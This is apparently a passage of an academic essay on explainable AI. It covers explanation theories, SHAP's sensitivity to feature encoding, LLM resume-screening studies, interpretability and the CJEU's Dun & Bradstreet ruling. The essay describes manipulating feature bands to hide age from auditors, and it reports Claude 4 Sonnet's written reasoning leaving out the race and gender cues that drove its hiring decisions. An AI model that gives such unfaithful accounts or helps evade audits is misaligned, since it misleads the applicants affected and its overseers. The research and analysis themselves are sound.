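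The third premise relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli applies this idea to a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its learned generalisations play the role of beliefs, and assigning risk scores plays the role of an aim, though Zerilli does not claim that algorithms literally have beliefs. Suppose the tool rates prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness, if they have many previous offences, or if they have behaved badly in prison. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will give a low rating to a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7. Zerilli also cites research in which people could predict the ratings of a real tool with 137 variables from only a prisoner's age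 and number of previous convictions.

Prediction matters to Zerilli because it lets people check an explanation. If a factor produced a decision, we should be able to predict the same decision from it again. This test is attractive because it gives minimalists a way to reject just-so stories. It also explains why Zerilli is content with a simplification. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people could see that this was a bad reason without knowing any of the network's weights.

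But predictive success can't be the only requirement. Zerilli discusses a tool that never receives a prisoner's race but does receive age and criminal history, which correlate with race. He thinks an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. This seems too generous, because a prisoner who wants to challenge the score needs to know whether to object to the use of race itself or of criminal records.

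Zerilli allows that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance to repair a malfunction or to make sense of a baffling correlation. One system linked asthma to a higher chance of recovery among pneumonia patients, probably because hospitals treated those with asthma more aggressively. That explanation concerns how the training data came about, so here even Zerilli's account leads to the kind of design fact that maximalists want to include.

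Zerilli's account also includes the algorithm's aim, which in Nora's case is to predict how long she would stay. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would therefore mention the target variable, which the usual list of features leaves out. Zerilli considers the aims of such systems rather trivial compared with their beliefs. The hospital algorithm suggests otherwise, since the most important fact about it was that its aim was to predict costs.

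### Whether an algorithm has reasons

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and algorithmic decision-making are equally opaque. One difference is that giving a reason can bind the person who gives it. A recruiter who tells Nora that she changed jobs too often will feel some pressure to apply the same standard to the next applicant. If separate software generates the explanation after the algorithm has produced its score, the explanation has no effect on the next applicant's score.

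Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want explanations in terms of reasons for a different purpose, which is to let a person be responsible for the decision. They imagine that Herbert, a personnel manager, uses a system that ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants. If the system rejects applicants automatically and nobody could have foreseen that it would discriminate, there may be nobody to blame. They propose that a person such as Herbert should often make the final decision. He can be responsible for it only if he knows enough about what he is doing, so he needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.

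Baum and colleagues think reasons suit this purpose because Herbert can weigh them against what he knows. They describe a system that makes the best recommendation its information allows, and a person who has information the system lacks. The combined information shows that the recommendation is terrible, but the person can't see this without knowing what the system relied on. A formula for the loss function would probably not help Herbert here. But if he knew that April had spent the two-year gap in her CV caring for a parent, it would help him to learn that the system had counted the gap against her.

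Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it is to act for a reason. On the first, a reason is a state of the person that causes the action or disposes the person towards it. Such a state involves an attitude about what counts in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to that. On the second, an explanation by reasons shows the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to say accurately why the decision-maker thought each consideration worth acting on. Graff denies that opaque models, or the tools for explaining them, meet this condition. He prefers to call the tools' outputs causal explanations, because talk of reasons may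 lead people to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

Zerilli has a partial answer. He says it is crucial that an explanation be brief and predict well, and he accepts that one that doesn't mention beliefs could be sufficient. If Graff is right, a company can still tell Nora that short stays lower the score. But the comparison with people is weaker, since we accept short reasons from a person partly because the person can defend them. If Nora asks a recruiter why short stays should count against her, the recruiter can say that replacing staff is expensive. An explanation tool can't provide such a defence, and the company can do so only by discussing the choice of target.

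The word "reason" may matter less for Baum and colleagues. Herbert needs to know what the recommendation relied on, and he could learn that from an accurate causal explanation. He would have to decide for himself whether it was a good reason, but a responsible manager should arguably do that anyway.

### A simple model of a complicated one

Short explanations also have to be accurate, and many of the tools that produce them explain a simpler model built to imitate the original algorithm, either everywhere or near one case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* compares this to teaching schoolchildren Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. A trained engineer knows when to stop trusting Newtonian physics, but a rejected applicant does not know where the simple model stops being reliable, which is why the paper calls such explanations at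 best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, work through an example with an invented law school and 150 made-up applicants. A small neural network admits or rejects applicants based on their college grades and law school admission test scores. The boundary between the two groups is a curve, which the explanation tool approximates with a straight line. The line and the curve almost coincide around a test score of 165. At a score of 175, however, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the line could reapply and be rejected again.

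A defender of these tools would say the applicant with 175 should get her own line, fitted to the part of the curve near her. Babic and Cohen reply that the school would then be giving applicants different rules. In their example, the line that explains one student's rejection would have admitted another student the school also rejected. If the two compared explanations, they would conclude that the school had been insincere with at least one of them.

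Babic and Cohen compare the tool to a clerk who explains a judge's parole decisions by looking for a pattern in that morning's results. Everyone who got parole had passed a high-school equivalency test, so the clerk tells a prisoner that he was refused because he had not. The clerk might instead have noticed that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. Zerilli could use the same example to defend his test, since neither pattern would predict the judge's decisions on other mornings. The two sides are closer than they look, because both would reject a short explanation that does not keep predicting the model's outputs, including for altered versions of the same case. An explanation that does predict them avoids much of Babic and Cohen's criticism.

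Babic and Cohen also consider an objection from Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a bank's reasons for a refusal have to be legitimate but need not be the actual ones. If the applicant's credit score and income are both low, the bank may cite either, even if it can't tell which one led its algorithm to refuse. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a man whose date says she is turning him down because he is under six feet tall, and who later sees her with someone who is five foot eight. It would not console him to hear that height is an acceptable reason even though it wasn't hers. They are surely right that he wanted to know her actual reason, but Hadfield's standard tests something different, which is whether the bank could defend the refusal.

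Counterfactual explanations largely avoid these objections if the company finds them by running the original model. If the network would have admitted the applicant with a 3.4 average, then telling her so gives her a true explanation. Babic and Cohen agree that letting people try different inputs is somewhat useful, but they would prefer a model simple enough for people to read. On their invented data, a simple linear model makes nine mistakes and the network makes six, and they would rather face such trade-offs openly than pretend that an approximation removes them. With the linear model, the school could publish how many points it gives for grades and for the test. This remedy puts some mathematics back into the explanation, but only the learned function and not the training behind it.

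### Scores that depend on the encoding

Some tools give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known numbers of this kind come from SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among that person's features. The share of feature i is

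φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and f(S) is the score one would expect from knowing only the features in S. The sum covers every such set. In other words, we reveal a person's features one at a time, note how much the expected score moves when we reveal feature i, and average over all the possible orders.

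The way a feature is encoded can change how features rank in importance. Suppose a lender has four customers, aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and its score adds 0.1 points for each year of age to some points for education. Ann is 30, ten years below the average, so her age contributes −1. If her education contributes −0.5, age is the more important feature. Now suppose the lender groups ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", and replaces each age with the median of its group. Ann counts as 40, the average rises to 42.5, and her age contributes only −0.25. Education now ranks first, even though the lender's formula is the same.

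Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found the same effect in survey data from Virginia. They trained models made up of many decision trees to predict who earned more than $50,000, using data on 46,144 people, and who had public health insurance, using data on 25,524. For one person in the income data, they kept the model fixed and sorted age into 12 bands of equal width. Age fell from first to fifth in importance, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Age moved by as many as 20 places for some people in experiments where the researchers retrained the model on the banded ages, but there the model had changed as well.

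Hwang and colleagues also tested how far a dishonest company could exploit this without retraining the model. They used an optimisation procedure to search for age bands that made age look unimportant. Depending on the data and the number of bands, 89 to 97 percent of the explanations still added up to the model's original prediction, so an auditor who checked only that would notice little. In the insurance data, treating Black and White people as a single category made race look almost irrelevant, and 98 percent of those explanations still added up to the original prediction.

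Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for ordinary, honest banding. Patel trained a model on American census data from 1994, froze it, and explained its predictions for 120 people with their ages in three, five or ten bands. SHAP uses random sampling, so its scores vary between runs. Banding moved the typical score for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP did, and it changed the predicted outcome for at most 5.8 percent of people. But the three most important features typically stayed the same. LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, was noisier, and rerunning it disturbed the ranking more than banding did.

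A minimalist who tells people the top three features is making a better-supported claim than one who tells them that age accounted for 30 percent of the result. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Hwang and colleagues were partly looking for the most damaging bands, and the studies used different data and models.

Patel also proves that, for the version of SHAP in the study, banding the ages is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model's output for a person with the banded age, compared with other people whose ages are also banded. In the small example, the second explanation was really about a 40-year-old Ann. An auditor can guard against this trick by requiring the company to calculate its explanations from the inputs the model used for the decision. That won't help if the company banded the ages before training, because the model then received only banded ages.

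### Hiding the main reason

These results support Kasirzadeh's worry that firms could use easily understood explanations to conceal what mattered most. A firm can also do this with counterfactuals, without saying anything false. Suppose a lender's algorithm marks down young applicants, and would have approved a 25-year-old if she had earned £15,000 more or if she had been 35. The lender can tell her about the income without mentioning her age.

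Minimalists can reply that a long explanation also makes it easy to hide things. Few applicants would find the age penalty in forty pages about the network's architecture, and a single sentence about age would serve them better. But they need somebody other than the company to choose that sentence, or at least to check it. This seems right, but it means the short explanation is safe only if somebody has access to the full one. The checker needs the model, and also needs to know how the company prepared the data to learn whether it picked its age bands for a purpose.

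### No explanation at all

The most radical way to leave out the mathematics is to give no explanation at all. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes important but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Other philosophers hold that a sufficiently accurate algorithm needs no explanation even when the stakes are high, and Buijsman (2026) reviews their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. Alex London argues that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining any individual outcome.

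Buijsman replies that algorithms usually advise people, so an accurate algorithm does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, mostly because they stuck to their first answer when the advice differed. In another, people agreed with a system 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and still agreed 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. In a third, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

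These experiments are good evidence that accuracy is not enough. They don't support the maximalist, because the results compare people with and without advice, or people whose systems differed in actual or stated accuracy, rather than people given different amounts of technical detail. The recruiters needed some way to tell which recommendations to distrust. Knowing that the system had used too little data on older applicants might have helped them, but the formula for its loss function probably would not have. In the chess experiments, people did better with explanations they could act on, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those explanations were compared with ones that had no content.

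Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person makes the decision and can explain it without mentioning the system. A recruiter might read every application and use the algorithm only to catch things he had missed. If he rejected Nora for reasons of his own, he could leave the algorithm's mathematics out of the explanation because he had made the decision himself. But if he read only the fifty applications the algorithm ranked highest, and hers was not among them, he would have no reasons of his own to give her.

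## Decisions made by language models

Kasirzadeh's argument was about networks whose designers choose a list of numeric features. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. A company can now give it Nora's CV and a job description and ask whether to interview her, and nobody has to decide in advance that the length of her earlier jobs matters, or measure it.

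This partly answers one of Kasirzadeh's complaints. If Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, she can describe them in a covering letter, and the model will receive it. Her description may still not affect the decision, just as the defendant's remorse did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's experiment.

The narrower version of Kasirzadeh's argument still holds, because a reasonable change of representation can reverse a decision. Text can describe the same career in far more ways than a table of numbers can, and anyone who can use the model can try some of these descriptions.

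### What the model receives

The representation now has several parts, and different people choose them.

| Part of the representation | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| The wording and layout of the CV | The applicant, and whatever software extracts the text |
| The instructions, the order of the candidates and the form of the answer | The company |
| The division of the text into tokens | The model's developer, before training |
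| The activations inside the network | Nobody |

Tokens are common words or fragments of words. A common surname may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers turns these lists into new ones, called activations. The output depends on the activations, as it did on the features in Kasirzadeh's example. But the activations are a product of training, and nobody knows in advance what they represent.

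The target variable is harder to find. The developer's loss function mostly measured how well the model predicted text, which has little to do with hiring. Any stand-in for "a good employee" would be in the company's instructions. A company that asks only for "the strongest candidates" has not chosen a target, so it has none to explain to Nora or defend.

### The same career in other words

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether the same qualifications get the same result when a CV presents them differently. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV: the original with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of damage caused by software that extracts text from documents. An automatic check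 removed any version that lost a required fact or added a skill. Six open models then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. Switching both CVs from the original to another version changed the result in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

In these figures, a move into or out of a tie counts as a change, and a fifth of the pairs were between candidates from the same tier of competence, whose order may matter little. A change could also correct a mistake. The models were small, with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights, and much weaker than the best available. Still, the most accurate of them, a version of Llama 3.1 that put the stronger candidate ahead 78 percent of the time, changed its result in 30 percent of comparisons. Stability alone does not make a method good, since a simple keyword search changed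 its result in only 4 percent of comparisons but put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

Sensitivity to polish is easier to defend than sensitivity to units, because good prose is some evidence that an applicant writes well, which matters for some jobs. But that defence does not cover damage from text extraction, which changed more results than polishing did (47 percent against 40) in the one model for which Chen and Xiao give separate figures.

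### Order, format and background

A candidate's place in a list is a cleaner test because it carries no information about her. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) notes that a growing number of researchers recommend comparing candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, arguing that relative judgements are more consistent. Comparing candidates also allows the order in which they are listed to affect the decision.

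In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 CVs for 14 jobs by removing required skills from a basic CV or adding desirable ones. They gave pairs of CVs to four open models. All four chose the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

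Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about invented job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. In rankings of four, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average (uncertainty range 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking out of nine. This result came from a single check, which the researchers did not correct for the many other comparisons they made. The models always tied candidates with identical profiles, so order mattered only when the profiles differed. Two rewordings of the instructions, tested only in hiring, had no detectable effect.

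The two studies used different models and asked for different kinds of answer, so they don't contradict each other. But a company can't assume it knows which position its own model favours. The prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) told the model not to favour the first candidate, which would have been a warning about the wrong candidate for the models that Roy and colleagues tested.

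A model's decision can also depend on the form of answer requested. Roy and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 to score applicants for a software job out of 100. The basic CV averaged 72, and removing three required skills lowered the average to 59.5. When they asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions every time. A company with a cutoff of 60 would therefore reject the weaker applicant if it asked for scores, but interview her if it asked for a yes or no.

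Seemingly irrelevant information about an employer can change a language model's hiring recommendations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs under names that signalled different races and genders. With short prompts that warned against bias, the models recommended Black and White candidates for interview at almost the same rate. When the researchers added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back.

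Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found no racial or gender gap that remained after correction, but they used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't show that realistic background information has become harmless. Some apparent unfairness may also come from a general sensitivity to changes in the input. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) reports that models used to retrieve CVs for a job can be as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes in either.

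The choice of representation can still make a difference to the decision, and the company can usually describe it without mathematics. "You lost because your CV came first" might be true, and anyone can understand it, but it doesn't explain why the order mattered.

### Having every weight

With the nearest-neighbour rule, the company could explain why the unit mattered by telling Nora how many points a year of experience was worth. Nobody has a comparable answer ready for a language model, even when all the mathematics is public. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that Roy and colleagues tested, for free, but reading its roughly 120 billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,500 years.

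A language model's weights, together with the text and the rules of arithmetic, determine its scores for every possible next token. Working out the scores this way is close to the kind of derivation Hempel and Oppenheim wanted, and a computer can do it quickly despite its length. The main problem is that the derivation treats every multiplication alike, so it doesn't show which ones put the first CV at a disadvantage, or whether the same ones would matter for another pair of candidates.

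The only way to find out what a model would have done with a different text is to run it on that text, which anyone with ordinary access to the model can do without having the weights. The complete mathematical description therefore adds almost nothing to counterfactual explanations. Its advantage is that it lets researchers examine and change the inside of the network.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that adding more mathematics is enough to make an explanation fuller. It is less of a problem for Kasirzadeh, who asks for the design choices rather than a list of weights. But those choices don't explain much here either. Nora could know that the developer chose to train the model to predict text and still not know why it matters whether her CV comes first.

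### Looking for parts

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think the missing explanation lies between the weights and the behaviour. They recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms. To explain how a heart pumps blood, biologists identify the chambers and valves, work out what each does, and show how they work together, rather than listing the heart's molecules.

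Researchers would first break a network's behaviour into smaller tasks, which Kästner and Crook call decomposition. They would then find the parts of the network that carry out each task (localisation) and, if possible, build a working model from what they had learned about those parts (recomposition). Programmers usually don't design these parts, because they form during training.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A feature-based explanation would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and let people predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

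Rabiza argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that single neurons are often poor parts to use in an explanation. A neuron's arithmetic is simple, but examining it in isolation doesn't reveal what it contributes to the network. Rabiza describes a 2021 OpenAI project that instead traced a group of connected neurons in an image classifier. Early layers detected simple edge patterns, later layers combined these into lines, and even later layers combined the lines into curves. The researchers also set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch, which is a demanding test of whether they had understood it.

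An explanation of this kind could suit both camps because it describes the inside of the algorithm, as maximalists want, but a person can still follow it. However, Kästner and Crook accept that the approach may take far more time and labour than tools such as LIME, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that it has had only limited use outside research.

Karvonen and Marks applied a simpler version of the idea to hiring. They averaged a model's activations over texts about each of two groups and took the difference between the averages as a direction inside the network. They then shifted the model's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. In the four open models they tested, racial gaps reached 11 percentage points before the shift, which reduced every gap to less than 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios but also worked on real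 CVs where the only hint of race was a link to a college, such as a historically Black one, which is good evidence that they captured something the models were using.

### More than one mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Experiments in 2025 cast doubt on the natural assumption that each behaviour has only one such explanation and that careful work will eventually find it.

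Suppose a company interviews applicants who have either a degree or an apprenticeship, but not both. One algorithm could find everyone who has at least one of these and then remove those who have both. Another could look for people with only a degree and people with only an apprenticeship, and accept anyone in either group. Both algorithms reject an applicant who has both qualifications, but the first selects her before removing her, while the second never selects her.

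Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute the either-but-not-both function (XOR). The network was small enough for them to check every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

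Larger networks generally had more explanations, although training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. These results all come from toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in real language models. But they think anyone who believes it doesn't has to show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a related problem in language models. They examined causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to matching changes. To compare them, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

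In one of the paper's tasks, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the right one. With a flexible enough map, this algorithm fitted the models almost perfectly. It fitted just as well when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The paper also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will align any network with any algorithm for a task the network can do.

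Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, which combine activations through weighted sums. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Everything fits if researchers allow every map, but any restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what they wanted to discover. Testing on new cases helps somewhat, since the flexible maps failed on sentences with names they had not been trained on.

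Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Their main example is about grammar, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model stores two numbers about the subject of a sentence. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and the model continues with "is" if this number is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

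Now a researcher treats the sum of the two numbers as one variable and their difference as another. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To give the man's sentence the woman's sum without changing the difference, the researcher adds 1 to both numbers, which produces (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, and the model continues with "are". The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, but only the researcher's choice of variables connected the two. The paper reports finding false connections of this kind in real language models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

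The person explaining a network chooses a representation, as the company did when it counted in years. An auditor who made the same mistake with a hiring model could report that the model used gender when it did not. Karvonen and Marks run less risk of this because they took their direction from other texts instead of searching for one that would produce a particular result, and because the gap shrank when they neutralised the direction.

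Having several explanations doesn't always matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. The applicant with both a degree and an apprenticeship would get the same advice from either algorithm, since either qualification alone would have got her an interview. But she might want to complain about the procedure itself, and then it matters whether she was rejected because of a deliberate exclusion or a failure to match. Anyone who offers her a mechanistic explanation should therefore disclose the variables and the map behind it, and check that the same explanation doesn't fit an untrained network equally well.

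### The model's own account

Most companies will not trace mechanisms to answer Nora. They can instead prompt the language model to explain its decision, and within seconds it will generate a fluent paragraph, perhaps about her limited experience with databases. This is a convenient minimal explanation. Nora could also ask further questions, which would meet Miller's demand that explanations be interactive, but she can't tell from the paragraph whether the explanation is true.

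Karvonen and Marks studied a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning before each decision and recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than others. For 63 CVs, changing the signs of race or gender reversed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned either. Some of these decisions might also have changed if the researchers had run the model again, so the reasoning may not have been misleading in all 63 cases. But chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 10 to 11 points, and the reasoning did not disclose its cause.

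A model's account can also be wrong about the CV. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for required skills from CVs and asked models to mark each skill as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 percent of the removals, and MiniMax-M3 only 26 percent. If a company using MiniMax-M3 told an applicant that she had met a requirement, it might well be wrong.

Other researchers are more positive about models' explanations of themselves, because these explanations help to predict the models' behaviour. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) cites one such paper, which has "a positive case for faithfulness" in its title. This predictive value is compatible with what Karvonen and Marks found, since explanations that mention skills and experience could predict most decisions quite well and still leave out race whenever it affected the decision.

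Reasons that a model writes after its decision cannot have influenced it, but reasons written beforehand become part of the text from which the model produces the decision, and so part of the representation. These reasons can affect the decision, since asking for reasoning removed the racial gap in one of the settings that Karvonen and Marks tried. But they can still leave out other things that influenced the decision.

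A company can test a language model's account of its decision without looking inside the model. Suppose the account is that Nora didn't get an interview because she had too little experience with databases. The company can add some to her CV and run the model again several times. It can then restore the original CV and change her name or her place in the list of candidates. If the added experience gets her an interview, her lack of it did make a difference. If a new name or place also gets her one, the account was incomplete. These tests need no mathematics beyond counting, but Nora can't run them herself because she doesn't have the company's instructions to the model or the other candidates' CVs.

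## What people refused by an algorithm are owed

Design facts can help explain a refusal even when no one has a duty to disclose them. Such a duty needs a legal or moral basis. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far EU law provides that basis.

### CK's credit score

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her too great a risk in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her this information. The agency went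 to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not enable her to understand her score. The agency told her nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the agency had done its duty. CK challenged that conclusion, and a Vienna court had to work out exactly what the agency owed her.

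"Equal weighting" means little without the scale of each factor. If age is scored out of 10 and address out of 100, a formula that adds the two weights them equally, but address can matter ten times as much. Nora had the same problem when the company counted a year of experience the same as one point on a test.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least four things:

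- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced her score;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which people with different data get the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the Advocate General's opinion to the court before its judgment, reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation.

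There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal implied that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

### What the formula would have told her

The agency's real formula is secret, but an invented one can show what CK would learn from the expert's list. Suppose the agency adds up points for three factors and treats anyone who scores below 50 as a bad risk. People under 30 get 10 points for age, and everyone else gets 25. CK is 29. She gets 15 points for her address and 20 for how long she has lived there, so her score is 10 + 15 + 20 = 45. With the four items on the list, she could repeat this sum and see that the agency gives her the same points for age as an 18-year-old, and that turning 30 would raise her score to 60.

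The intervals are part of the representation, so the expert was asking for some of what a maximalist wants. But the list leaves out the reason for dividing ages at 30, the data the agency used to work out the points, and what the score was supposed to predict. The Vienna court may have noticed the gap, because it asked the Court of Justice whether CK should also learn where the parameters came from.

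The comparison cases would let her test the formula. If the agency gave her a formula that was wrong for one customer in ten, 25 randomly chosen customers would all fit it with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent, so she would probably catch the mistake. If the formula was wrong for only one customer in a hundred, all 25 would fit it about 78 percent of the time. The check would probably expose a formula that was often wrong, but it could easily miss a rare exception, and CK might be that exception. It also wouldn't work if the agency could pick the 25 customers itself.

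### The ruling

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

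Minimalists should like most of this ruling, but it doesn't fully support their position. The court found that disclosing a complex formula is not enough by itself, but it did not find that companies never have to disclose one. The words "actually applied" also rule out a simple account that doesn't match the calculation, however easily CK could follow it.

The court's reasoning supports a right to more than a list of features. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court reasoned that they can't make full use of these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision. For example, someone can't contest the agency's age bands without knowing that it uses them.

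The agency could meet much of this demand with a sentence such as "We estimate how likely people are to pay from their age, their address and how long they have lived there." That gives the target variable and the features without a formula. The court did not specify what counts as a principle, but if "principles" includes the choice of target, as it naturally might, the ruling gives some support to the strong maximalist thesis that explanations given to decision subjects must include design facts.

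### Changing the person and keeping the procedure

The court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to explain CK's credit profile by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on the ruling, calls it a good method and refers readers to Wachter and colleagues.

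In the invented example, the agency could tell CK that she would have passed at 30. But this method changes only CK's data, not how the agency represents it. If the agency had started the upper age band at 28, she would have scored 60 at 29, and no change to her own data would reveal this. The statement about turning 30 at least gives her a hint, because she can ask why the agency chose that age. She would lose that hint if the agency mentioned only her address.

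This method also cannot explain the contradiction that troubled the Vienna court. One result made CK look very creditworthy and another made her look like a bad risk. If the agency used the same data for both, the difference must lie in the procedure, and imagining her older or at another address would not explain it. The Court of Justice suggested varying the data, but in the same case it also held that, if the two results really did differ, the agency had to explain why and describe the procedure and principles behind the actual profile.

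### Whether CK can check what she is told

Advocate General Richard de la Tour would have given CK more power to check, arguing that the information must be complete enough for her to verify a "consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also argued that companies need not disclose their algorithms, which most people can't understand, as long as they describe the method, the criteria and how much each criterion counts.

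Satisfying both demands is hard. CK might know the three factors and roughly how much each counts, and still be unable to tell whether her points add up to 45 or 55. Richard de la Tour recognised the difficulty and suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help her understand the decision. If a proper check would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, he wanted the company to give the information to the data protection authority or a court.

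The CJEU adopted this last idea. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information has to give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

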